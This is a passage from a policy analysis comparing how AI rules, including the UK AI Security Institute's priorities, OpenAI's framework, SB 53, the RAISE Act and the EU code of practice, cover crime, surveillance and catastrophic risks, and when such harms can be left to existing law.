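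Britain explicitly included ordinary crime among its AI security priorities. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is closer to real displacement than anything in the survey experiments, because a public body announced which subjects it would leave aside. But the change didn't benefit only work on catastrophic risks, since the institute also got a new team to study criminal misuse.

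| Rule or institution | Low-end outputs | Cheap crime and surveillance | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | Left to its other policies | Covers hacking at scale; leaves out most fraud and surveillance | Covers biological and chemical weapons and severe hacking |
| SB 53 | Left to other law | Covers only enormous crimes by an unsupervised model | Covers |
| RAISE Act | Left to other law | Mostly left to other law | Covers |
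| EU code of practice | Mostly left to other law | Covers hacking and mass manipulation; leaves out most fraud | Covers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Studies child sexual abuse material; doesn't focus on bias | Studies fraud and hacking | Studies |

AI rules can reasonably leave a harm to other laws when those laws work. Fraud was illegal long before chatbots, and a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a model wrote the messages. Building a bomb is a crime whether the recipe came from a chatbot or a library. Fake sexual images needed new rules, such as the EU's ban, because many older laws dealt with publishing them rather than making them.

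Surveillance is the hardest to leave to other laws, because much of it may be legal and no law or code in the table would require an agency's AI supplier to assess the risk. The UK institute could study the problem but has no power to stop an agency from buying the service.
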